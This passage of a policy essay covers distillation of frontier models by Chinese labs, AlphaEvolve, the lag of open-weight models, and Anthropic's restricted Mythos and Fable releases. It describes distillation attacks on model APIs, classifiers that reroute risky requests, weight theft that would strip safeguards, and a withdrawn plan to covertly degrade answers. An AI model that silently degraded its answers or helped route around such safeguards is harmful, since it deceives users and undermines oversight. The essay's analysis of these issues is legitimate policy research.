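
Xian left out some of the time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) shows that the model was first available from June 9 to June 12, when a US export-control order led the company to suspend it, and again from July 1. Fable was therefore available for about 18 of the 37 days between its first release and K3's launch. Moonshot could also have added some of Fable's answers to a nearly finished model, whereas the joke assumes it would have had to start from scratch after Fable appeared. The s1 experiment shows how quick fine-tuning on a small set can be.

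Still, 37 days left Fable very little time to contribute much to K3. Training a base model of K3's size normally takes months. Moonshot then fine-tuned the model, used reinforcement learning to produce nine specialist versions, and distilled those into one model, according to the notes on the technical report in Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*. Another model's answers are normally most useful for fine-tuning, so Moonshot would have had to collect Fable's answers, fine-tune on them, and complete the later steps in about five weeks. Lambert concludes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that Fable "likely had no impact" on K3 as a teacher, though it could help later models.

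The September advisory nevertheless states that Moonshot took "significant" Fable data to train K3, but does not give the amount or the date. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in July that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from GPT, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

The timing doesn't rule out training on older Claude models, which Moonshot could have questioned for months. *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, a blog post by ignacyr, calls it unconfirmed but plausible that Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's data. Some Chinese models call themselves Claude, and Lambert thinks this comes from fine-tuning on another model's full reasoning text. But a model can also pick up the name from web pages that quote Claude, and its use of the name doesn't indicate which version it learned from. Given the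 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic counted, it seems likely that Moonshot trained K3 on some Claude answers, but unlikely that Fable's answers in particular contributed much.

### How much Chinese models owe to American ones

Several people who build or study AI models think that politicians exaggerate how much Chinese developers depend on the answers of leading models. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, considers these answers an efficient way to start reasoning training, but "far from being the primary driver" of Chinese progress. Kevin Xu, an investor who writes about Chinese technology, argues in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* that losing access would set some companies back temporarily, and would hurt independent ones most because large firms such as ByteDance have plenty of data from their own products.

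Lambert's view is between theirs and the government's. He thinks a company entering an area where it has no training data can gain a lot quickly from a leading model's answers, but that distillation as a whole is not crucial to what Chinese companies achieve after the base model. He expects it to keep losing importance because developers now get more of a model's final ability from reinforcement learning. He has a stake in the matter, since open models such as Olmo depend on answers from other people's models. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, he worries that the phrase "distillation attacks" will discredit an ordinary research technique, but he still thinks it is important to stop companies from breaking into services to extract more than the developer meant to show.

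On the other side, Just Security quoted Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, as saying that theft by distillation is "part of the reason" for rapid Chinese progress. Beren and Lambert could agree, since neither denies that distillation helps. The dispute is about how much it helps. Many of the replies that Shen collected are about whether it is theft to copy answers that nobody owns the copyright to, which does not affect how much a follower gains.

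Nobody outside these companies has trained the same large model with and without the American answers, which would settle how much those answers help. DeepSeek's test on the 32-billion-parameter model is the closest substitute, and it probably overstates the benefit to a leading Chinese company, which can do much more reinforcement learning on a much stronger base model. But MiniMax presumably would not have risked 13 million exchanges if they brought no benefit. The most reasonable guess is that distillation has saved these companies weeks or months on particular skills, such as using software tools, and that they would have reached most of their present ability without it.

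### What distillation still requires

A follower first needs a strong base model, and building one takes chips and data that the teacher's answers can't supply. It then needs more chips for reinforcement learning. The student has to make its own attempts rather than copy the teacher's answers, because this training strengthens or weakens what the student itself did. Lambert notes that generating those attempts takes most of the compute. The teacher can still suggest problems or grade the results.

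Choosing a teacher also takes skill. Lambert reports that answers from some teachers unexpectedly make a student worse, and that the teams behind two of the best open sets of reasoning examples found it very hard to switch to the strongest models as teachers. A smaller model was often a better teacher. Two followers can buy the same answers and get very different models, depending on their absorptive capacity.

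A student model that only imitates its teacher usually falls a little short of it, as DeepSeek's distilled model did. But a student can surpass its teacher if the follower improves the teacher's answers before training on them. If a teacher solves a hard problem in 30 percent of its attempts, the chance that at least one of eight independent attempts is right is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94 percent. A follower that can check the answers can keep only the correct ones, so the training set is far more reliable than the teacher. The follower can also use one teacher for coding and another for mathematics, then continue with reinforcement learning.

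Lambert believes that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, was for a time better than the company's largest model partly because it had been trained on answers from versions of that larger one. Distillation may therefore help a follower get close to the leader, but the follower needs its own research and computing to pass it. K3's lead over Opus 4.8 on Moonshot's tests is compatible with this, although nobody has shown that K3 was trained on Opus 4.8's answers.

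Once a student model's weights are public, developers can train other models on its answers. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American start-up Thinking Machines used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its own model, Inkling. If Kimi was trained on Claude's answers, a little of Claude's ability reached Inkling without Thinking Machines querying Claude. Anthropic argues that a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. An open-weight student is uncontained from the day of its release, and the original model's developer cannot withdraw it by closing accounts.

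A leader can make distillation harder while still selling answers by hiding the reasoning, checking who its customers are and looking for suspicious patterns of use. The agencies recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected copiers, though an honest customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers without warning. Toner (2026), a policy researcher who testified to the Senate in April, described a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use. Lambert thinks fully preventing distillation is almost impossible while a company sells direct access to its best models, and that restricting chips would do far more.

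The leader could instead show the AI's answers only to its own staff, and release the finished chips, drugs or proofs. Followers could still study these and train on any code or proofs among them, but they could no longer choose the questions or collect millions of worked answers on the skill they lacked. Hospitals, schools and small companies also couldn't ask the AI their own questions, which is what most customers now pay for.

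## New algorithms and the gap between leading and following developers

A leading developer that shows its AI's answers only to its own staff could still publish or sell an algorithm the AI has found. A better way of training AI looks more useful to a follower than a drug or a proof, because the follower is trying to train AI. Google DeepMind already has a system that finds such algorithms and has used one to speed up the training of its own models.

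### How AlphaEvolve searches

Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve on May 14, 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). A user gives the system a working program, marks the parts it may rewrite, and supplies an evaluator, code that runs a program and returns a score. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the cycle that the system then repeats. It picks a promising program from its collection, plus a few others for inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores. A Gemini model suggests edits to particular lines. The evaluator runs the edited program, which joins the collection with its score. A fast, cheap model makes most of the suggestions, and a stronger one occasionally contributes.

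A bad suggestion wastes only some computing time, because the evaluator gives it a low score. But the evaluator also limits AlphaEvolve to problems where a computer can score the answers. AlphaEvolve can look for a faster program, which a computer can time, but not for a better drug that someone has to test in a laboratory.

### What the discoveries are worth to someone else

AlphaEvolve's most famous result concerns matrices, the tables of numbers that a computer multiplies repeatedly when it trains a neural network. The schoolbook method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles the 4×4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a scheme that needs 48 and works for complex as well as ordinary numbers. Google put the scheme online, and about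 a month later three French researchers had derived a version that doesn't use complex numbers. The result spread quickly, but it saves only 2 percent of the multiplications in Strassen's method.

The faster training code came from a different discovery, a better rule for choosing tile sizes in one important routine. Chips multiply large matrices in small tiles, and the best tile size depends on the chip and the shape of the matrices. With AlphaEvolve's rule, the routine ran 23 percent faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. These figures imply that the routine had taken up only about 5 percent of the training time. A follower that saved the full 1 percent with the same rule would finish a 100-day training run one day early. It might save no time at all, because AlphaEvolve tuned the rule on Google's own TPU chips.

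Novikov and colleagues printed another discovery in full. It helps Google's data centers decide which machine should run a job, by giving each machine the score

−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*),

where *c* is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and *m* is the share of its free memory. If a job would take 20 percent of each, the machine scores −2.4. If it would take 20 percent of the processor capacity and 80 percent of the memory, the score is −5.25. The rule therefore avoids filling a machine's memory while its processors sit idle. It recovers 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity, which is a great deal of hardware at Google's size. Anyone can copy the formula, but AlphaEvolve fitted it to Google's mix of jobs, so it may do less elsewhere.

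The chip circuit would have helped a follower least. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a TPU, but other design software independently found the same bits at a later stage. The system has since become a regular tool for designing TPUs, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), which quotes Jeff Dean on a "counterintuitive" circuit that went into the next generation of the chips.

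### Copying the system that finds them

A follower would gain more from AlphaEvolve itself, because it could apply the system to its own training code. Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* noted that researchers outside Google could not use AlphaEvolve when it was announced. But the white paper explained the system's cycle clearly enough for others to rebuild it, and *OpenEvolve* (2025), an open-source version, came out six days after the announcement. On one of Google's test problems, fitting 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii, OpenEvolve reached a sum of 2.634, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.635.

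Six days is a poor estimate of how much time the white paper saved. DeepMind had described a simpler system of the same kind, FunSearch, in 2023, and other groups had built on it. OpenEvolve's developer also knew that a result of 2.635 was possible, and changed the prompt to suggest optimization techniques when the search stalled. The system's suggestions came from commercial Google and Anthropic models, so the developer had rebuilt the search procedure but not the models it relied on.

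Later versions depended less on the leading developers. *CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. With an open-weight model of 30 billion parameters, it beat AlphaEvolve on both circle-in-a-square problems, at about a tenth of the cost of leading commercial models. AlphaEvolve remained well ahead on a set of problems about mathematical inequalities. All nine were mathematical puzzles whose evaluators are easy to write. A follower would need its own large training program to repeat the Gemini result, along with the chips to time it on and engineers who know which routine is worth speeding up.

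Google now also sells access to AlphaEvolve. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a limited preview for Google Cloud customers in December 2025, and general availability followed in July 2026. According to Google DeepMind, the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. That is a far bigger gain than Gemini's 1 percent, probably because Google's engineers had already heavily optimized their own code. Substrate, a chip-manufacturing start-up, used AlphaEvolve to make its lithography simulations several times faster. A follower may therefore gain much more from an ordinary customer account than from the 48-multiplication scheme, which got most of the attention.

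### From o1 to R1

None of AlphaEvolve's published discoveries changed what AI models could do, but the training method behind reasoning models did. Although people rather than an AI developed that method, its spread shows how quickly following developers can adopt a major advance.

OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024. It said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length before answering. Its charts showed scores rising with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning. OpenAI published a few complete examples of the reasoning. It did not reveal the algorithm, problems or amount of compute used in training, and it hid the full reasoning from customers, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

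DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, with its weights and a detailed paper. The paper first describes R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained from its V3 base model without worked solutions. The model attempted problems with answers that a program could check, and DeepSeek rewarded correct answers in the right format. DeepSeek then compared each attempt's reward with those of the model's other attempts at the same problem, by subtracting the average reward and dividing by the standard deviation.

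Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every weight is zero and the problem adds nothing to training. The method therefore works only if the base model already succeeds sometimes.

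R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 percent to 71 percent during training. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so for R1 itself DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples. DeepSeek's paper also described two approaches that had not worked, which probably saved other groups some experiments.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts R1 130 days behind, which is the time between the releases of o1-preview and R1. The gap depends heavily on which dates are compared. R1 came out only 46 days after the full version of o1, which was released in December 2024. But Reuters had reported on a secret OpenAI reasoning project, then called Q*, in November 2023. If that project led to o1, as people generally believe, OpenAI may have been more than a year ahead in research.

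It is also unclear how much o1 helped. DeepSeek had published its way of comparing attempts in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, so it was already working on reinforcement learning for mathematics. The release of o1 added good evidence that a much larger effort would succeed. Moonshot released a reasoning model trained in a broadly similar way in the same week as R1, which suggests that several companies were ready to act on that evidence. They may also have learned from o1's answers, as American officials have alleged DeepSeek did.

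*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cycle in three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic). A leading company pulls ahead with an advance, then others work out what it did and close the gap. The paper estimates that in each new era open models have taken half as long to catch up as in the one before. Three eras give only two such comparisons, so this is weak evidence of a trend. The paper's claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work is an exaggeration, but R1 did match o1 more closely on tests than in everyday usefulness.

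### Compute, shared methods and company secrets

If methods spread within months, a leader's advantage should come mainly from compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tested this in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They calculated each model's training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10²³ operations for the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, trained on 2 trillion tokens. They compared compute with scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

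Their regression, a standard statistical method for separating several influences on a result, has the form

ln[*y*/(1 − *y*)] = constant + 0.79 log<sub>10</sub>(*C*) + period + developer + remainder,

where *y* is the score, corrected for guessing, and *C* is training compute. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which keeps predictions between 0 and 100 percent. The period term captures methods that improved for everyone. The developer term captures what one company consistently does better than others with the same compute, and the remainder is whatever is peculiar to a single model.

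Dividing a term by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result converts it into a multiple of compute. The term for the last period, from July 2024 to March 2025, is 0.69, which converts to about 7.5. So a developer in that period needed about 1/7.5 as much compute for a given score as one in the first period, from October 2022 to September 2023. The developer terms range more widely. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got about 2.3 times as much out of its compute, and Microsoft and Nvidia about 60 times. The estimate for OpenAI is about 10 times, but it is too imprecise to rule out no advantage. Efficiency also varied among models from the same company. Among the main developers, a model near the top of the range was 41 times as efficient as one near the bottom.

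Even so, compute accounts for 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier (among the best models of the day). The table shows how much each of the four terms contributed to two changes: the rise in the top score from Llama 2 to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and the drop in size of the smallest model from a major developer that could score 15 percent, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

| Source of change, in log-odds | Best model: Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model scoring 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
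|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Methods shared by everyone | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Peculiar to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 | +0.1 |

GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2, and the extra compute alone would predict a larger rise in the score than the one observed. Minitron scored slightly higher than Flan-UL2 with about a fiftieth of the compute. Shared methods and Nvidia's own methods contributed about equally to that result.

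### Why secrets matter more below the frontier

The size of the numbers explains both results. A secret that makes compute ten times as productive is very valuable, but it helps far less than a 5,000-fold increase in compute. When the target is a fixed score, a developer doesn't need more compute every year, and each better method reduces the compute needed to reach that score.

A follower trying to match the leader's existing system has a fixed target, so methods should matter more for the lag than the 80 to 90 percent figure suggests. Data from Epoch AI support this. DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Epoch AI's index of overall ability about three months after Claude's release, with an estimated eighth of the training compute. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 slightly outscored xAI's Grok 4, released the previous July, with little more than a hundredth of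 the compute. Epoch AI calls its compute estimate for Grok 4 speculative, and none of these estimates include the compute behind any answers from other companies' models that a follower may have trained on.

Mertens and colleagues' developer term covers good data, skilled engineering and the use of larger models as teachers, as well as secrets. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model, already trained on 8 trillion tokens, and training the result further. By the same formula, the larger model took about 300 times the compute counted for Minitron. An outsider with Nvidia's method but no large model to cut down could not have made Minitron with a fiftieth of the compute used for Flan-UL2.

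The 7.5-fold gain in shared methods is uncertain too. All of it had appeared by the middle period, October 2023 to June 2024, and the estimate for the last period is no higher. When Mertens and colleagues counted only the 122 models from major developers, the gain was about 2.2-fold and statistically indistinguishable from no gain. Perhaps smaller developers were mostly catching up with methods that the major ones already used.

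The sample is less varied than it looks, because 770 of the models on its main source, a public leaderboard, descend from only 211 base models. The compute figures for some of the largest commercial models are outsiders' estimates, although the overall pattern stayed the same when Mertens and colleagues left those models out. They got similar results on a mathematics test, where the shared gain was 11-fold. But they excluded reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on how much computing these models do while answering. The study therefore leaves out the most important new method of the period, and it does not cover models released after March 2025.

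### Methods that pay off only at scale

The regression assumes that a better method multiplies everyone's compute by the same factor, whatever the size of their model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that this is wrong for the most important advances of the past. Thompson worked on both studies. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms increased efficiency about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To find out which changes were responsible, Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed.

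Most improvements were minor, at less than twofold each. They also overlapped, so together they gave a 7.9-fold improvement over an older type of network, rather than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains. A follower that collects a leader's small tricks one at a time may likewise get less from them than the separate figures suggest.

Two larger changes gave bigger gains to developers with more compute. One was the move from LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time, to transformers, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and which nearly all language models now use. The other was a change in how developers divided additional compute between model size and training data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers advised using most of it for a bigger model, but in 2022 DeepMind researchers showed that developers should increase both in equal proportion.

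Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain by 2023. The move to transformers contributed a factor of 352 and the better balance a factor of 3.7. Because gains multiply, logarithms give the fair comparison, and by that measure these two changes made up 88 percent of the total [(ln 352 + ln 3.7)/ln 3,360].

The advantage of transformers was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a higher level that took more compute. A developer with only enough compute to reach the lower level would have gained about a quarter as much from the same published paper. If the next big method follows the same pattern, a leak would help a rival with a large data center far more than it would help a university group. Differences in developers' ability to understand and use outside research would have the same effect.

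However, these results depend on a long extrapolation. The test models had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and Kimi K3 has about 100,000 times as many as the largest of them. Gundlach and colleagues also assumed that developers had followed the advice of 2020 and 2022, which is uncertain for many models. Two past changes are too few to predict whether future methods will favor large developers. R1's distilled versions and the s1 experiment show that some later methods are cheap to use, at least for someone who starts with another company's base model.

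### How far behind open-weight models are

Followers' progress is easiest to measure with open-weight models, because anyone can test them and their release dates are public. The usual method is to find the first day a closed model had reached an open model's score. Raschka did this with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on November 4, 2026, matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. By December 3 no open model had done better, so the lag had grown to 93 days. A lag measured this way grows by one day every day until a better open model is released, which is one reason published figures differ.

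The choice of test matters more. Epoch AI averages the lag over several months on an index that combines many benchmarks. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, which estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time it takes a human, for a model to complete it half the time. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) averages the lags on 18 separate benchmarks. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses Artificial Analysis's main index, one model at a time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists results for particular skills, such as understanding photographs of half-assembled furniture.

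| Source and date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best American open model, Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Dborin, June 2026 | Average of 18 benchmarks | Just under 5 months |
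| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability, average since January | 4 months |

Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models, and the task length closed models could handle was doubling every 5.5 months, so Mozilla calculated the lag as 5.5 × log<sub>2</sub>(1.74), or 4.4 months. Open models were doubling faster, every 3.9 months, and would catch up in about 11 months if both rates continued.

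Such forecasts have a poor record. Dborin drew a line through the lags on Artificial Analysis's main index, and it reached zero on December 3, 2026. He doubted the result because the average over all 18 benchmarks had stayed flat. The forecast was wrong, since Raschka found a lag of 93 days on that day. Much of the progress on the main index had come from coding, where open models have done well. They trail further in other areas, such as the furniture test and cybersecurity, where the lag is six or seven months. Epoch AI's average was three months in October 2025, so on that measure the gap had widened slightly by May.

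A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in ability. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the main index, matching GPT-5.4's score from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had by then reached 60. All these figures start from public releases, so they exclude any time a company spent using a model privately before selling it. The true lag is therefore longer, unless followers also hold back their best models. Developers can also train with popular tests in mind, which would make an open model look closer to the leader than it is.

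Ergo's position is a reason not to attribute the lag to compute alone. Amazon can buy far more advanced chips than Moonshot, yet Amazon's model was nearly three months further behind. Amazon may not have been trying for the highest score, but a follower with plenty of compute still needs the people and methods to use it well.

The lag also reflects every kind of help a follower gets. Moonshot could read published papers, study the leaders' products, train on their answers, hire experienced staff and run its own experiments, and the three to five months between most open models and the leaders don't separate their effects. The lag therefore estimates *A* but not *U*, the unaided time, so a short lag could mean that the leaders' outputs help a great deal or that followers hardly need them.

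## Restricted release in 2026: Claude Mythos, Claude Fable and withheld evidence

The lag between leaders and followers reflects many kinds of help, so it would be useful to see how well followers keep up with a model they can hardly use. Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 came close to such a test. The company announced the model in April but gave it only to selected partners, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Until June, everyone else saw little more than the results of the partners' work. Followers could still question Anthropic's older models, so the test covers only what Mythos added.

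### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The partners were organizations that defend computer systems or maintain software that many others depend on. Anthropic called the program Project Glasswing, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts its size at more than $100 million. A partner could use the model to search for flaws, then repair them and send the fixes to its users. Anthropic kept the weights and few people could query the model, but the public got safer software. This is about as close as any company has come to selling a contained AI's work while withholding the AI.

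A repair is also an output that others can study, because it shows where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that an open-weight model could turn published repairs into working attacks before users had received the repairs. This is a serious problem for anyone slow to update, but it doesn't help anyone build another model like Mythos.

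When Anthropic released the next version in June, it wrote that a well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing the model's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Anthropic did not think such states were making this a priority.

### What Fable 5 would not help with

That next version came out on June 9, 2026, in two forms with the same weights. Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners, and Claude Fable 5 went on sale to everyone. Fable came with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for risky requests. When a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported at launch that its classifiers affected fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

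Anthropic took two further measures against developers trying to catch up. It limited distillation, which it feared would spread nearly the same abilities to models released without suitable safeguards, and it began keeping records of all use for 30 days so that it could find attacks spread over many requests. But users suspected of distillation still got answers from Opus 4.8, which were good training material for a company with a weaker model, so the limit made distillation less useful but did not end it.

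The other limit was on help with building frontier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for both models, gives as examples the software for the main stage of training, systems for training on many machines at once, and the design of AI chips. In section 1.5, Anthropic said it was worried about helping other developers in "building powerful AI systems that pose similar risks," perhaps without safeguards as strong as its own. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but a classifier also works on the developers most willing to break that rule, who were the ones Anthropic most wanted to slow.

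So a leading developer had concluded that its model's answers might help others build comparable systems with weaker controls, and had changed a product because of it. Anthropic added that it was unsure how severe the risk was. Its other findings suggest that the help was still limited in June. After using Mythos 5 extensively, Anthropic judged that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, especially the senior ones, and it had not seen AI lastingly double the company's pace. On that evidence, the limit denied rivals a very good assistant, but one far from able to do the work of a research staff.

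### The hidden limit and the objections to it

Anthropic has since replaced its original wording for this limit, which Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reproduces. Under that wording, Fable would still answer requests about frontier development, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful, for example by changing the prompt or adjusting the model, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

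The paragraph was deep in a 319-page document, but researchers found it within hours. Goldman (2026) collected their reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called the policy "anti-science." Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, thought the policy strengthened the argument that companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's own effort to build an AI scientist, joked that Fable would become "a bit dumb" when asked about the AI side of Alzheimer's research.

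Anthropic backed down the next day. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. By June 11 the system card described a visible limit like the others. When it applies, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told of the switch.

Hiding the limit would have made it harder for a rival to tell which of its requests Anthropic had caught. But honest users would have had the same difficulty, so they could not have reported requests caught by mistake and would have had reason to suspect any poor answer. Anthropic warned that the visible version might catch more harmless requests until it improved the classifiers, so 0.03 percent is probably too low for the version customers got.

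Making the limit visible dealt with the complaint about honesty, but people still disagree about whether there should be a limit at all. The argument for one is that a company selling research help to everyone speeds up careless developers along with careful ones. Fable's limit withholds a small part of that help, chosen as the part most useful to a follower, and leaves the rest on sale. The aim is to raise *A*, the time a follower takes with the leader's outputs, without much affecting anyone else.

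One difficulty is deciding which research to limit. Anthropic says the classifiers are narrow and should not affect the vast majority of AI research. But someone who wants to know how training makes a model deceptive has to train models, and may need much the same code as someone building a product. Lambert wrote that he could no longer trust the best available model in his own field. If the limit slows outside safety researchers, it may also raise *N*, the time the leader needs to stay ahead, because everyone would wait longer for methods of control.

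Critics also worry about Anthropic's power. Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai pointed out that Anthropic kept using its best model for its own frontier research while restricting others. The policy protects Anthropic's lead whatever its motive, and Anthropic decided which research counted as frontier development. Lambert doubts that one company can control such a powerful technology for long and considers an open ecosystem much safer.

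Both sides may have overestimated what the limit could do in June. A rival whose requests Fable refused could still use Opus 4.8, OpenAI's models or an open-weight model. It lost only Fable's advantage over the best of these, which would probably have saved it only a little time. If one company's model became far more capable than any other available, the limit would slow careless developers considerably, and Howard's objection would be much stronger.

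### METR's estimate and the missing evidence

How much a rival loses also depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, which outsiders normally have to guess from public releases. METR, the nonprofit behind the task-length measurements, had more evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people full time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

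METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests:

| Calculation | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from the index | 1.9 times |
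| 95 percent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 times |

METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less closely tuned to such tests than other companies' models. Even the main estimate is weak evidence about work without clear right answers, which is a large part of research.

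METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up by the time of the assessment, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If the effects of these causes add together, Anthropic would have moved at 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help and 2 times with it, so AI would have made it about 1.7 times as fast. By comparison, AlphaEvolve's best-known contribution to Gemini shortened training by 1 percent.

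A customer can't buy all of that advantage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies have stronger models than the ones they sell and can run them with far more computing power. A follower also needs good researchers to give the AI worthwhile tasks. Still, if METR is roughly right, research help is one of the most valuable things a follower could get from a leader, and Anthropic's reason for limiting it had become stronger since June.

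Anthropic applied the same reasoning to METR's findings. It had the right to remove non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

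Withholding the missing pages is a sensible precaution if they show, for example, which training methods improved most, because a rival could copy those methods and they would spread easily. But it also prevents outsiders from properly checking the conclusion. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further, which may matter more for the future than the estimate of two. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR also acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently.

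Anthropic's August risk report shows how much readers can lose when evidence is withheld. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also thought it plausible that the true figure was above 2. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two."

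The difference matters because Anthropic had tied a warning threshold to this kind of speed-up. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Readers could not tell from the public version how close the judgment was, and they learned this only because Anthropic had let METR read both versions.

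A company that redacts evidence to slow its rivals can also hide whatever would embarrass it or invite regulation, and readers can't tell why a given passage was removed. There is no sign that Anthropic hid anything for those other reasons, and it let METR publish a conclusion that was not very reassuring. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should obtain the full report, which would at least let someone other than the company and its chosen evaluator check it. That would work only if Congress kept the contents from other developers.

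The redactions could not remove every benefit to followers. METR, an outside organization with inside access, estimated that AI-run research may have nearly doubled a leading company's pace. Anyone deciding whether to spend heavily on such research can now use that estimate. Anthropic could have prevented this demonstration effect only by suppressing METR's main finding.

### How long other developers took to match Mythos

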